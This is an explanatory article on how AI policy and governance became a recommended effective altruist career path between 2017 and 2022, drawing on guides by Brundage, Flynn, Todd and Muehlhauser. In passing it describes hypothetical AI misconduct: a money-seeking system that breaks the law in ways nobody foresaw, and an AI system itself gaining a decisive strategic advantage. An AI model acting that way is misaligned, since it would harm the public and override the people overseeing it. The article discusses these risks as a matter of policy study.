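# The rise of AI policy and governance as an effective altruist career path, 2017–2022

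## What did "AI policy career" mean in 2017?

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, which some apply to their donations and others to their choice of job. Between 2017 and 2022, organisations in the movement came to recommend work on AI policy and governance as one of the most valuable careers open to their audience. Few governments at the time were concerned with advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most mental tasks.

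Much of the advice on jobs came from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that began in Oxford in 2011. It publishes research on careers and advises people individually. Its name is roughly the number of hours in a full-time working life. Its staff told Conn in an interview that this is enough time to make some planning worthwhile but far too little to work on every problem, so people have to choose which ones to work on.

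### Picking a problem

Effective altruists compared problems by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is how much harm a problem does or threatens. Neglectedness is how little money and effort already go into it. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours often called "solvability", is how much of the problem extra effort would remove. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Todd favors problems that rate highly on all three because an extra person makes the most difference there. One more person may make little difference to a huge problem that many people already work on.

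Wiblin, then director of research at 80,000 Hours, applied the test to AI in a 2017 profile of the problem.

| Factor | Score | Estimate behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | A 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years |
| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | About $10 million of funding a year |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would cut the risk by about 1% |

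By 80,000 Hours' estimates, doubling the effort meant finding roughly another $10 million a year. If that removed a hundredth of a 1–10% risk, it would lower the chance of catastrophe by between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000, which is a small reduction, but in the risk of a very large harm. Every input was a judgement that 80,000 Hours reached after interviewing a handful of experts. The scores also covered AI risk as a whole and didn't separate policy from technical research.

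How much such a reduction is worth depends heavily on whether one accepts longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. A catastrophe that ended human civilisation would kill the people alive at the time, and on this view the loss would also include everything that later generations might have had. People who weren't longtermists could also worry about a 1–10% risk within a century, but longtermists had reason to make it one of their top priorities. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the field's largest funder, reasoned similarly. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* rated the cause as extremely important, despite considerable uncertainty about the risks, and as highly neglected in important respects.

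Career capital is the stock of skills, credentials, contacts and reputation that helps a person have more impact later. 80,000 Hours' *Starter Guide* (2022) presents it as a way of investing in yourself. The idea allows for jobs that do little good directly. A junior post in a legislature, for example, might have no bearing on advanced AI this year but still be a sensible move if it leads to work with more impact.

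### Policy, strategy and governance

80,000 Hours set out what it meant by an AI policy career in Miles Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, published in June 2017. Brundage was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a University of Oxford centre that studied humanity's long-run prospects. The guide defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI". Brundage chose "societal" over "governmental" because companies and other bodies make many of the decisions. The definition therefore applied as much to someone drafting rules on what an AI laboratory should publish as to a congressional staffer.

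This work differed from technical AI safety. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk on Open Philanthropy's work, Dewey (2017) distinguished misalignment risks, the danger that AI systems will not reliably do what people want, from strategic risks, which come from how governments, companies and other influential actors respond as AI becomes powerful. People in policy were supposed to deal with the strategic risks, which Brundage thought could end in disaster even if engineers learned to control AI systems perfectly.

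"AI strategy" was a looser term. Brundage used it for big-picture questions, such as whether a few actors or many should hold advanced AI, and mostly classed these as long-term AI policy. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) described the subject as understanding how geopolitics, governance structures and strategic trends will affect the development of advanced AI. Carrick Flynn, who managed FHI's AI strategy programme, called it the study of how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI, including its political, economic, military and ethical sides, in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn distinguished this from "AI policy implementation", the lobbying, negotiating, administering and allocating of funds that would put its conclusions into effect. Jade Leung, who commented on a draft, pointed out that between the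 two, someone would have to work out which policy mechanisms could deliver a given strategy.

The word that later became the name of the whole field was, in 2017, one label among several. Flynn quoted a draft by the political scientist Allan Dafoe that divided AI strategy into four clusters and compared them to the work of building a new city:

- The technical landscape covers inputs and constraints, like the price and strength of steel.
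- AI politics concerns the motives of residents, developers and businesses, and how they might cooperate instead of harming one another.
- AI governance asks which infrastructure, laws and norms would make the best city, and proposes masterplans.
- AI policy is the crafting of the actual measures that get the city built.

Dafoe thus treated policy as part of strategy, while Brundage did the reverse. Flynn warned readers that the terms were tentative and not necessarily standard. From about 2018, "AI governance" became the usual name for all of this work, covering the norms, institutions and rules that shape how people build and use AI. People still used the older terms, though, and it is hard to tell from a job title of these years whether its holder wrote papers or briefed ministers.

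### Short-term and long-term issues

Another distinction had more influence on which jobs effective altruists recommended. In the guide, Brundage separated short-term AI policy, which covered issues society was already grappling with, from long-term AI policy, which covered issues that would arise, or become far more acute, only once AI was much more advanced. Short-term issues included liability for driverless cars, algorithmic bias, automated surveillance and fairly small-scale job losses. Long-term issues included accidents with highly capable systems and the geopolitical instability those systems might cause.

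An accident in this sense can happen without a malfunction. The guide's mildest example is a system whose goal is to make money and which breaks the law to do so, in ways nobody foresaw during testing. A badly specified goal in a broader and more powerful system could cause a global catastrophe.

The arms-race worry is that competition could lead AI developers to neglect safety. Brundage explained how this could happen in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview that 80,000 Hours published alongside the guide. If safety measures reduce performance, a company or country that fears losing its lead has a reason to skimp on them. It might add hardware, data and sensors to a system before it understands the full range of what the system might do. Its rivals have the same incentive, so even if researchers find good safety methods, the competitors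 still have to be persuaded to use them. Brundage thought this coordination problem had received less attention than the technical one, and named it as a particularly important question for the long run.

Brundage argued for prioritizing long-term issues because the stakes were much larger and the thinking much less developed, so a new contribution should count for more. The guide also included reasons to work on current issues. People who work on an existing problem can be surer that it is real and that they are helping. They also gain experience, and some of the same legal frameworks and tools might carry over to more powerful systems.

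The guide called the distinction "not very solid", since the labels depend on timing that nobody knew. Long-term issues might arrive sooner than many people expected, and the most severe economic effects, though they sound like an extension of today's worries about jobs, might come later than the safety problems. A survey of hundreds of AI researchers, which the Future of Humanity Institute summarised that summer, gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years, but with a great deal of uncertainty.

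Some subjects also involved both short-term and long-term issues. Brundage told Wiblin that he tried to work on problems that span time horizons, such as security. The Islamic State group was already arming consumer drones that had little or no autonomy, and a recent contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, had pitted automated hacking against automated defence. It was unclear whether later dangers would be extensions of these or different in kind. Institutions were also hard to classify. Wiblin's profile listed the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, among the places focused on short-term issues, whereas Brundage's guide listed it under both short-term and long-term issues.

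So the distinction is best read as being about how capable the systems are, with time as a rough proxy. This also fits how effective altruists used it, since they complained that hardly anyone worked on the consequences of very capable AI, whenever it might arrive.

### How small the field was

Brundage estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work specifically concerned highly capable future systems. The guide gives no count to support this figure, so it is an insider's impression, but the other evidence also suggests the share was small.

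AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post by Sebastian Farquhar, then at FHI, gives the best contemporary funding figures. Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term prospects) from machine superintelligence, and arrived at $1.75 million for 2014 and about $6.6 million for 2016. Most of the growth was in technical work. AI strategy received about $0.8 million in 2014 and $1.5 million in 2016, so its share of the total fell from nearly a half to less than a quarter. FHI and its partner centre made up the only large-scale group working on strategy. As Farquhar said, the industry figures are very rough, because they rely on conversations about how researchers spent their time and an assumed cost of $300,000 per person. The totals exclude near-term AI policy.

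Farquhar suspected that non-technical work lagged because it was harder to explain how to get into it, and he suggested building a pipeline, perhaps a master's or doctoral course. Brundage's guide appeared four months later and included Farquhar in its acknowledgments for comments. The Future of Humanity Institute described the guide's purpose as expanding the pipeline of workers for AI strategy.

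There were not many places for that pipeline to lead. Wiblin's profile named the likely centres of long-term policy research:

- FHI
- Dafoe's project on the global politics of AI at Yale
- the AI laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI
- the Alan Turing Institute in London
- two Cambridge centres, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

Brundage's guide has a similar list of eight entries, which it describes as nearly comprehensive. The list in the current version starts with the Centre for the Governance of AI, which did not exist until 2018, so Wiblin's list is the safer source on the field in 2017.

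Headcounts are less certain. Wiblin put the number of people in the world working directly on making AI safe at fewer than 100, in both technical and non-technical roles. *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, a career review for 80,000 Hours (Todd, 2021), gives an estimate of perhaps 20 to 50 full-time technical safety researchers and only a handful of people working on strategy or long-term policy. The review was published in November 2021 but does not date the estimate. It looks out of date for 2021, since Hilton, in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, counted around 300 people working on the problem in August 2022. Farquhar's figures for the end of 2016 come to about a dozen technical researchers at the main non-profit and company teams, excluding academics on grants, so a total of 20 to 50 would be roughly right for 2017 or 2018.

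### What governments were doing

Governments had begun to discuss AI, mostly AI that already existed. The leading American example was the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the White House released in the last months of the Obama administration. It followed five public workshops and a call for comments that drew 161 responses. It advised regulators to start from the existing rules for a product and consider whether they covered the risks that AI added or needed adapting, using self-driving cars and drones as examples. A second White House report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), came out that December and dealt with jobs.

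Advanced AI received some attention. The interagency group behind the October report had the task of watching for important milestones in the technology. But the covering letter called it "very unlikely" that machines would match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years. *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016), from the trade site Robohub, observed that the administration had left most of the bigger questions to future legislators and was not pushing for broad regulation of AI.

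The following summer, Brundage told Wiblin that the Trump administration had not yet nominated anyone to direct the White House science office and that its plans for AI were unknown. Governments were discussing AI a lot, he said, but creating few new institutions. Members of Congress had just formed an AI caucus, which focused mainly on the future of work.

The field also had no programme for governments to adopt. Brundage said in the same interview that researchers had a better idea than before of what they wanted to avoid, but nothing yet that was "super actionable". The guide said it expected that putting long-term policy into practice would not become especially critical for years. It still called the work one of the most promising ways for the right person to contribute to the world, and told anyone interested to dive in headfirst.

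## What did the first career guides tell people to do?

Brundage described four kinds of work in AI policy. Researchers would analyse the big questions, evaluate proposed solutions and come up with new ones. People inside governments and companies would gather views from those affected, negotiate solutions their colleagues could accept and put them into effect. Advocates would promote good solutions and make more people aware of the problems. Recruiters would talk newcomers through the options and introduce them to employers.

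The guide goes into detail only on research and practice. Brundage uses "researcher" to mean someone who works out new policy ideas, whether in a university, a nonprofit, a company or a government. He thought governments rarely came up with fundamentally new ideas about long-term AI, though this might change as they came to see its importance for security and the economy. A practitioner puts ideas into effect, for example as an official at the US National Security Council or an analyst for a congressional science committee. Practitioners need stronger social skills than researchers, but one person could do both kinds of work.

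### Why research came first

Brundage advised people with research experience to seriously consider using it on these questions, because there were few good proposals for advocates to promote. Advocacy might become critical later, if a solution needed the support of many different groups.

This argument about the order of the work assumed that researchers would have time to develop proposals before governments wanted them. It also left would-be practitioners in an awkward position, since anyone who wanted a senior government post in ten years needed to start working toward it already. Brundage suggested that people without clear credentials in long-term AI spend the next few years gaining knowledge and experience, instead of trying to join the best possible organisation right away.

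Brundage couldn't have named that organisation anyway, because the best place to implement policy would depend on which policies people had developed by then, and the field was changing fast (OpenAI hadn't existed two years earlier). His general advice was to aim for the most senior relevant position in a government or a major AI company, and to be ready to move. Wiblin saw a risk that someone's career might go well but leave them working for a congressional committee with no say over AI. Brundage replied that taking one job wouldn't stop anyone from moving to another, and that a person whose committee was losing relevance should think about leaving.

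Brundage regarded some jobs mainly as a way to get experience, including those in local and state government, except in places like California that might set an example for others. He was noncommittal about the armed forces and intelligence services, where a senior policy or strategy post might give someone influence. Wiblin pointed out that these are enormous bureaucracies, so a given employee is unlikely to be in the right place at the right time. Brundage was keener on arms control, which he admitted was a weak area for the AI safety and policy community. When Wiblin asked him for a vacancy he wished someone would fill, he named a policy research post at DeepMind.

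### What to learn, and from whom

The ideal entrant would know a little about many disciplines and a lot about at least one. Brundage explained what each could contribute.

| Field | What it offers |
|---|---|
| AI | Telling hype from reality and judging how the technology might develop |
| Political science and public policy | How institutions work, and past cases such as nuclear arms races |
| Law | The detailed problems that organisations will face, and legal tools for influencing AI |
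| Economics | The future of work, and game theory for coordination problems |
| Philosophy | Framing questions rigorously and comparing possible futures |
| Security studies | Military and intelligence uses of AI, on which the field had few experts |

An undergraduate could consider a double major in computer science and either political science, public policy or economics. Everyone else could catch up on AI with an online course and then read roughly three AI papers a week. The aim was "interactional expertise", knowing enough to talk casually with AI researchers at a conference but not enough to write an original paper.

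Brundage told Wiblin that there was no minimum level of technical knowledge. Someone who wants to understand how authoritarian states might use AI can start with the literature on surveillance and coercion, which requires no technical background. People with very strong technical skills would also be useful, for instance in work on the game theory of arms races. He was similarly flexible about doctorates. A PhD opens up more jobs, and universities often require one for particular posts, but it takes years that a person could spend on something else. His colleagues at FHI were in, or would soon start, programmes ranging from machine learning to zoology.

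A lot of the guide is about networking, because newcomers had to talk to people to learn much of the analysis. Much of it was unpublished, and some circulated only in internal Google Docs. Brundage told newcomers to go to both technical and policy conferences, contact researchers, and express interest in organisations with no listed vacancies. FHI hosted many visitors who just wanted to learn about its work.

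He recommended internships on similar grounds. Officials and staffers know who the key people are and which issues are politically live, but rarely write this down. An intern could learn it in a legislature, a government agency, an advocacy group or the policy division of a company. Even a strategy job at a large technology firm would help, whether or not it involved AI.

Much of this suits people who are young and have some money. One reader, commenting on 80,000 Hours' forum post *80,000 Hours articles aimed at the EA community* (2017), which announced the guide, asked for "40,000 hours" material for people in mid-career. The reader wrote that someone with a mortgage or child support to pay can't realistically go back to graduate school or take an unpaid internship, but may have professional networks and expertise that people in their twenties lack. The complaint was about effective altruist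 career advice in general, and it applies only partly to Brundage's guide, which had a section for people moving into AI from other areas of policy.

### A test of 50 to 500 hours

An appendix to Brundage's guide includes career advice from Nick Beckstead, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who also funded AI research. Beckstead thought that a smart person could plausibly make progress alone because the field was so undeveloped. He suggested that people who were very interested and very self-directed spend 50 to 500 hours on a question to test their ability. He also suggested working independently for a few months, with a grant if money was the obstacle.

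He named three subjects he most wanted someone to work on:

- How to deploy AI systems safely when they can act across a very broad range of tasks.
- The most plausible or important ways in which transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) might arrive, and what companies, governments and researchers could realistically do in each case.
- The best milestones for tracking progress towards transformative AI, with the probability of reaching each within 5, 10 and 15 years.

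Beckstead had a paper in mind as the result. It could give a clear overview of one of these topics and compare the different approaches, or it could cover a smaller piece and either explain it unusually well or add something new. Other people could then judge the paper, though he didn't say how good it had to be.

The test suits research better than practice. Writing a paper independently shows whether a person can choose a question and stick with it, but not whether they can negotiate with colleagues. Beckstead thought skill at office politics was likely to be very important for practitioners and less essential for researchers.

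Working alone also made sense because there were few people to work under. When 80,000 Hours asked Beckstead for three possible PhD supervisors, he said he didn't know many people who were taking students in these areas, and called Allan Dafoe the best bet. Another option was to do a doctorate at Oxford, even without an adviser who knew the subject, and look for chances to collaborate with FHI. Beckstead still wanted independent researchers to seek advice from as many people as possible who thought deeply about the issues.

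### Two readers in 2017

Brundage described both moving from policy into AI and moving from AI into policy as typical ways into the field. A person reading the guide in June 2017 with a new degree in political science would have taken the first route, and one with a PhD in machine learning would have taken the second.

The political scientist already knows something about how institutions behave, and perhaps some statistics and game theory, but needs to learn about AI. They would start with an online course and the three papers a week, and might later take a master's degree in AI. Brundage would also have sent them to conferences such as We Robot, where legal scholars discuss the liability and military issues that robots raise, to see how AI policy differs from other policy. They would then choose a focus. For someone without research experience, the obvious next job is a junior one in or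 around government, with Beckstead's test on the side to see whether research is a realistic option. The question about milestones would be hard for a beginner, but a survey of how governments might respond to different scenarios would draw on their political science degree.

The machine learning PhD has technical expertise, which Brundage called an important and relatively rare asset in policy work. He was particularly excited about technical people moving into policy, because helping to shape the rules for a whole company or country might sometimes give them more influence over AI than working on individual technical projects. This reader lacks policy expertise but could gain it by teaming up with someone who has it, so that each learns from the other. Brundage advised looking over the whole range of policy issues before picking one. The DeepMind vacancy might have suited this person, as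 might a fellowship that places scientists in Congress or federal agencies. 80,000 Hours also had a guide to technical safety research, so the PhD had a serious alternative to policy that the political scientist mostly lacked.

Some of the people 80,000 Hours advised in these years had backgrounds that fit neither description. In notes to its annual review of December 2018, 80,000 Hours described Carina Prunkl, who had an Oxford doctorate in the philosophy of quantum mechanics and had planned an academic career in the philosophy of physics. After reading the organisation's research and getting advice, Prunkl joined FHI's research scholars programme and worked on the ethics and governance of AI. Another person it advised was Caleb W, a policy adviser in the New Zealand government who wanted to reduce existential risk but didn't know how. His advisers discussed postgraduate courses in the United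 States and Britain with him, and he went on to a security studies master's at Georgetown University in Washington. He thought there was a less than 50% chance that he would have been on that path without 80,000 Hours. The organisation chose these success stories itself, so they don't show how often its advice worked.

### How a newcomer could do harm

Brundage warned that people working on long-term policy could accidentally do more harm than good. They might make an arms race more likely by telling officials that machine intelligence could give their country a strategic advantage over its rivals, while saying too little about cooperation. The officials could reasonably conclude that they should build it first. People might also discredit the field with poor analysis or sensational claims, which would make it harder for others to be taken seriously.

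The first danger was hard to avoid because the idea was central to the field. When 80,000 Hours asked Beckstead for the biggest breakthrough in AI policy so far, his leading answer was that very rapid progress might give someone, or an AI system itself, a decisive strategic advantage. A newcomer who learned the subject properly would learn this idea early and then have to be careful about how they passed it on.

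Brundage had a similar worry about governments. He told Wiblin that it would help if they had some in-house AI experts. But he wasn't sure that anyone should rush to put governments in the lead on longer-term issues, since they might treat AI as a matter of national security and make a race worse. He wanted researchers to develop a more collaborative proposal first.

Wiblin asked whether people should hold back until they knew the subject well. Brundage thought the concern was reasonable but that not acting was also risky. The press would run Terminator pictures whatever anyone did, and a person who stayed away couldn't help. He recommended building confidence gradually, checking one's views against surveys of experts and staying modest about unfamiliar subjects. The guide's own safeguard was detailed discussion with experts, which was sensible but depended on the small number of experts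 having time for everyone who followed the advice.

### Stricter advice from 2018

80,000 Hours (2018) announced a numbered list of ten "priority paths", with AI policy and strategy first, in *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research*. It described all ten as extremely competitive, but great options to test for anyone who might be a good fit. Specialising in China was a separate path on the list.

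In the notes to its December 2018 review, 80,000 Hours described how it gave points to people who had changed their plans because of its advice. One example of a 100-point change was becoming an AI strategy researcher at FHI or OpenAI. Taking an entry-level policy role aimed at a pressing problem was typically worth 10 points. That score often went to people with roughly a one-in-ten chance of reaching a 100-point job, so a junior policy post counted largely as career capital.

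80,000 Hours published an article in January 2019 that urged "a significant number of people" to build expertise in American AI policy. Its general advice on the path is in Todd's 2021 career review. Some of the review's text is probably from around 2019, since it calls the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, founded in January 2019, "a new think tank".

Todd was more specific than Brundage about who should apply, and set a much higher bar for the political science graduate of 2017, whom Brundage had told to take an online course. Todd wrote that research posts would typically require the ability to get into a top-ten graduate school in a relevant subject. The first choice of degree was machine learning, for anyone who could get into a top-ten computer science school. Failing that, Todd recommended law at Yale or Harvard, international relations for those who wanted to do research,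 or strategic studies for those who wanted to implement policy. For government posts, it was best to be a US citizen and to have no "unconventional past" that could cause trouble in a politically sensitive role.

Todd also put more weight on jobs in government. Until recently, he wrote, it had been very hard to enter the field as a researcher without quickly becoming one of the top 30 or so people in it. Mentors were still scarce, although some organisations had begun to hire junior and mid-career staff. But policy positions "could absorb hundreds of people". Someone who couldn't get a research post could go into government or keep building expertise until the field was bigger.

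The warning about harm had also become a rule for the early years of a career, which Todd told entrants to spend learning, meeting people and doing research, not pushing for a specific proposal. He cited the unilateralist's curse. When many people can each take an action alone, the person who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to take it, so it may happen even if most of them think it's a bad idea. Someone who launches a proposal without consulting others may be the person overestimating its benefits.

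### What Brundage advised in 2024

In later career advice, written while he was managing a team at OpenAI, Brundage (2024) called his old advice document "basically obsolete". The employers had changed the most. Anthropic was only a few years old, some nonprofits were only months old, and governments had had far fewer jobs specifically in AI policy until very recently. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* now recommends employers including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and Epoch AI, neither of which existed in 2017. Brundage told readers not to plan around a particular dream job, advice similar to what he had said about being opportunistic seven years earlier.

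His advice on technical knowledge had changed more. He still thought reading the research mattered, but he now thought the most important thing was an intuitive sense of what AI could do, which people get from experimenting a lot with different systems. He disliked the label "non-technical" because it treats a person's skills as fixed. Someone with no coding experience, for example, could gain a lot just from learning the basics, he said.

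Brundage also paid more attention to timing. He found many policy papers unhelpful because they were too abstract to act on or came out too late to be of most use. This was less of a problem in 2017, when there were few decisions about advanced AI for a paper to influence. By 2024, companies and governments were making such decisions, and their staff could see them coming sooner than outsiders could. That was one reason to work there, although staff would have less freedom to publish than academics and find it harder to be seen as neutral. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination*, a guide from after the release of ChatGPT, still described a lot of uncertainty about which strategies would be best, though some people in the field might be converging on a few ideas.

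The job market did not develop quite as Brundage had expected. In 2017 he had written that people might advance very quickly because the talent pool was so small, and had told Wiblin that competition for jobs would probably ease a little as organisations built larger teams. In 2024 his impression was that the field had too few senior researchers who could work independently and guide others, and too many junior ones who needed supervision. By "too many" he meant that each job drew a lot of applicants, and he still thought the field should be bigger. He had no data on this, but his impression fits the shortage of mentors that Todd described in 2021 and Beckstead's trouble naming supervisors in 2017. Brundage attributed the imbalance to the time it takes to gain experience in a field that was still young. He encouraged people to apply anyway, to get experience in other fields if they had to,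 and to learn to manage and mentor others, which were the skills in short supply.

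## What could people in these jobs propose?

In 2017, a congressional staffer who worried about advanced AI had very little to put in a bill. Brundage acknowledged this when his guide came out that June. Three months later, Flynn tried to explain the problem in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had been FHI's main recruiter for over a year and had to tell many talented people that there wasn't yet much for them to do.

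### Flynn's bottleneck

Flynn began with research, because before recommending a policy, people needed some idea of whether one group or many would end up with advanced AI, how to slow an arms race, and how openly researchers should publish. These questions were entangled and too vague for an ordinary research project. Flynn called the work of making them clear enough for other people to study "disentanglement research", a term he said he had made up for the post. His model for this work was Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who ran FHI.

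For example, Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft, wanted a good classification of the ways advanced AI might arrive, so that someone could say a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. It might arrive through steady, piecemeal improvement, as industrial technology did, or through a sudden jump to systems better than people at nearly everything. Researchers with different views on this had found it hard even to explain them to one another.

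Flynn thought very few people could do this work. He had tried and failed, and had watched more capable people struggle. The only predictor of success he knew of was having already done it well. Some of his reviewers doubted that the work was so central. They disagreed with him about how many well-defined questions were already available, and how much answering them would advance the field.

Until the research advanced, Flynn wrote, putting AI policy into practice was "mostly stalled". He listed questions that he didn't think anyone could answer yet:

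- Should intellectual property law for machine learning be tighter or looser?
- Should there be a national AI lab?
- Should the government spend more on AI research?
- How should it regulate lethal autonomous weapons?
- Should developers face strict liability for AI accidents, meaning that they pay for the harm even if they weren't careless?

He didn't want people to guess, because early choices are hard to reverse. It is difficult to pass a law that does the opposite of one you recently lobbied for, and easier to start an arms race than to stop it. Suppose a staffer persuaded Congress to fund a national lab, and researchers later concluded that it was pushing other countries to race. By then the lab would have employees, a budget and defenders in Congress.

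Flynn also distrusted the usual political instincts. He had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that openness and antitrust law might be bad in this area, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might be good. Nobody held these views firmly, and he found them very counter-intuitive, but he couldn't dismiss them.

Flynn made an exception for three recommendations: governments should fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good, and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested that governments run joint research projects in relatively neutral countries. Brundage replied that even these recommendations left a lot open, because there are many ways to try to avoid an arms race and nobody knew which was best. He added that a big international project might leak information or politicise the issue, and that governments could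 instead subsidise existing developers that allowed inspections.

Flynn advised most readers to prepare by getting good degrees, building career capital, and aiming for influential jobs, especially in the US federal government, even if the odds of getting one were low. He thought there might be only a short time to act once the strategy was clear, so people needed to be in position beforehand. Some could help immediately by taking administrative jobs, of which FHI alone had four to fill within months.

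### The case against waiting

In a long reply to Flynn's post, a commenter who claimed an inside view of policymaking in Washington agreed with most of it but thought that waiting for near-certainty was impractical. The commenter argued that because these were "wicked problems", confidence in any recommendation would have to stay fairly low, and at some point more research would not be worth doing.

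Other people would also act in the meantime. China had just released a national AI strategy, and the Center for a New American Security was hiring for a new AI programme. If effective altruists made no recommendations, governments would still make policy, but with less thought, and whoever had advised them would have more influence the next time. The commenter also saw advantages in making recommendations early. Officials who first heard about AI as a safety problem might think about it differently from those who first heard about it as a source of military power. A published idea would attract critics who could improve it. Mistakes would do less harm if people made them early and could reverse them, though the commenter conceded that it might be hard to tell which were reversible.

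Another commenter, who had experience of the medical establishment, argued that if ten smart effective altruists theorised about it from the outside, someone with years in it could refute them in minutes. On this view, people could use government jobs to find out what to propose, as well as to wait for others to work it out. A third reader searched FHI's website for "disentanglement", found nothing, and asked for three examples of the research Flynn wanted people to do.

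Flynn's caution makes most sense for policies that are hard to undo and might well do harm, such as creating a national lab. It makes less sense for gathering data on AI progress, which a government can easily stop doing. Flynn also compared a bad law with no law, while the commenter who wrote the long reply compared it with the law that someone else would write. In 2017 few governments were about to legislate on advanced AI, so Flynn's comparison was reasonable and waiting did little harm. But his plan depended on researchers finding a clear strategy before governments acted, and he didn't say what people should do if researchers hadn't found one by then.

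The post now carries the label "No longer endorsed", with no date or explanation. A reader who asked for an update three years later got no answer in the comments, so it is unclear which parts of the argument Flynn gave up. Other people kept using the argument, and in November 2021 Todd's career review still listed the need for disentanglement research as one of the field's main challenges.

### Still no list in 2021

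Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance, had money for good proposals but struggled to find them. His *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) begins with an example from nuclear security, and he had no comparable proposal for AI. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, Ash Carter and others wrote a report on the security of its nuclear weapons and briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill to help secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

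Muehlhauser found it difficult to identify what he called intermediate goals, such as a new law, that would make a good outcome from advanced AI more likely. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it might also increase the risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He used the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether the effect would be positive or negative.

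A calculation shows why this matters to a funder. In one of his footnotes, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, so its expected benefit is 40 units, or one for every $25,000. Now suppose that half of that 40% is a chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected benefit is then 0.2 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, which is zero, so the grant is no longer worth making even though it's just as likely to have a large effect.

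Open Philanthropy did support a few goals, such as better methods for checking that advanced AI systems are safe. But it wrote in another footnote that it had no concrete list, because its expectations were still changing too much.

The following summer, Muehlhauser (2021) reported in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field. They agreed on very little, and not even on whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be even less consensus than a few years earlier. Several people, including him, had tried to settle such questions through research, but it wasn't clear that the field was much better off. This counts against Flynn's expectation that good research would lead fairly directly to policy recommendations, although very few people had been doing the research.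 Dafoe's 2018 research agenda had organised many of the questions but had not settled them.

Muehlhauser's career advice was still close to Flynn's. He suggested that people spend years earning credibility in government or industry so they could be useful during an "AI crunch time," when the most important decisions would be made. He guessed that if it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years.

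One commenter flatly disagreed with Muehlhauser about the state of the research. The commenter had asked people at GovAI, CSET and other groups about gaps in the field, and was repeatedly told that nobody was working on policy proposals. The commenter found it fairly easy to come up with goals, such as making sure key decision-makers are well equipped for a crisis. One policy that followed was to set clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of this work in private, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already agree. Some objections to goals like the commenter's were that they wouldn't matter much, not that they would do harm.

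The shortage arose partly because funders and researchers wanted policies that would clearly improve the odds of surviving advanced AI, which ruled out many ordinary good-government measures. People who worked on policy day to day found this frustrating. One, who was trying to add advice on testing dangerous systems in isolation to voluntary US guidance for AI companies, pointed to a database of more than 250 policy proposals.

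### Movement by 2022

Sam Clarke guessed that about 60 people worked on AI governance out of concern for the very long term. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) placed their work on a range from theory to practice. Strategy researchers pick the broad goals, and tactics researchers find plans for reaching them. Policy developers turn a plan into a specific request, advocates take it to the right official, and civil servants carry it out.

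Clarke gave a few practical examples. Governments could commit to keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, or monitor AI development. Several effective altruist organisations had sent comments on the European Union's draft AI Act. A commenter doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone from strategy to implementation.

Clarke argued that developing a policy would teach people how policymaking works, even if nobody could be sure the policy was good, and that it would be bad to start learning this during a crisis. The long reply to Flynn had only touched on this reason for policy work. Clarke still warned against measures that might limit later choices, and preferred general ones that would help with many problems.

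GovAI, the research centre that left Oxford to become independent in 2021, was also becoming more practical. One of its staff wrote around then that most of its work had been fairly foundational, but that in the past year or two it had done more research that might give policymakers fairly concrete advice. This was mainly because the field was maturing and policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI. The same person described GovAI's policy work as cautious and said it seldom took a position on whether there should be more or less regulation.

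### The lists of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months many people were asking Muehlhauser what governments should do. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, quoted his earlier remark about the difficulty of choosing goals and added that "much has changed since then". The ideas, which he published that April, mostly concerned "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They included:

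- a licence to develop a frontier model, and another to assemble a large cluster of advanced chips
- tracking of advanced chips, with security features built into them
- safety tests, some of them by an independent auditor
- mandatory reporting of certain AI incidents
- clearer liability for developers whose systems cause harm
- a way to shut down large computing clusters quickly in an emergency

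He and Flynn had covered some of the same topics, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much the field had progressed in six years.

| Flynn's question, 2017 | Muehlhauser's tentative view, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Tighter or looser intellectual property law? | Tighter copyright rules might buy time, but not a priority |
| A national AI lab? | No view given; shared national computing for researchers is probably unhelpful |
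| More government money for AI research? | Probably harmful in general; useful for selected safety research |
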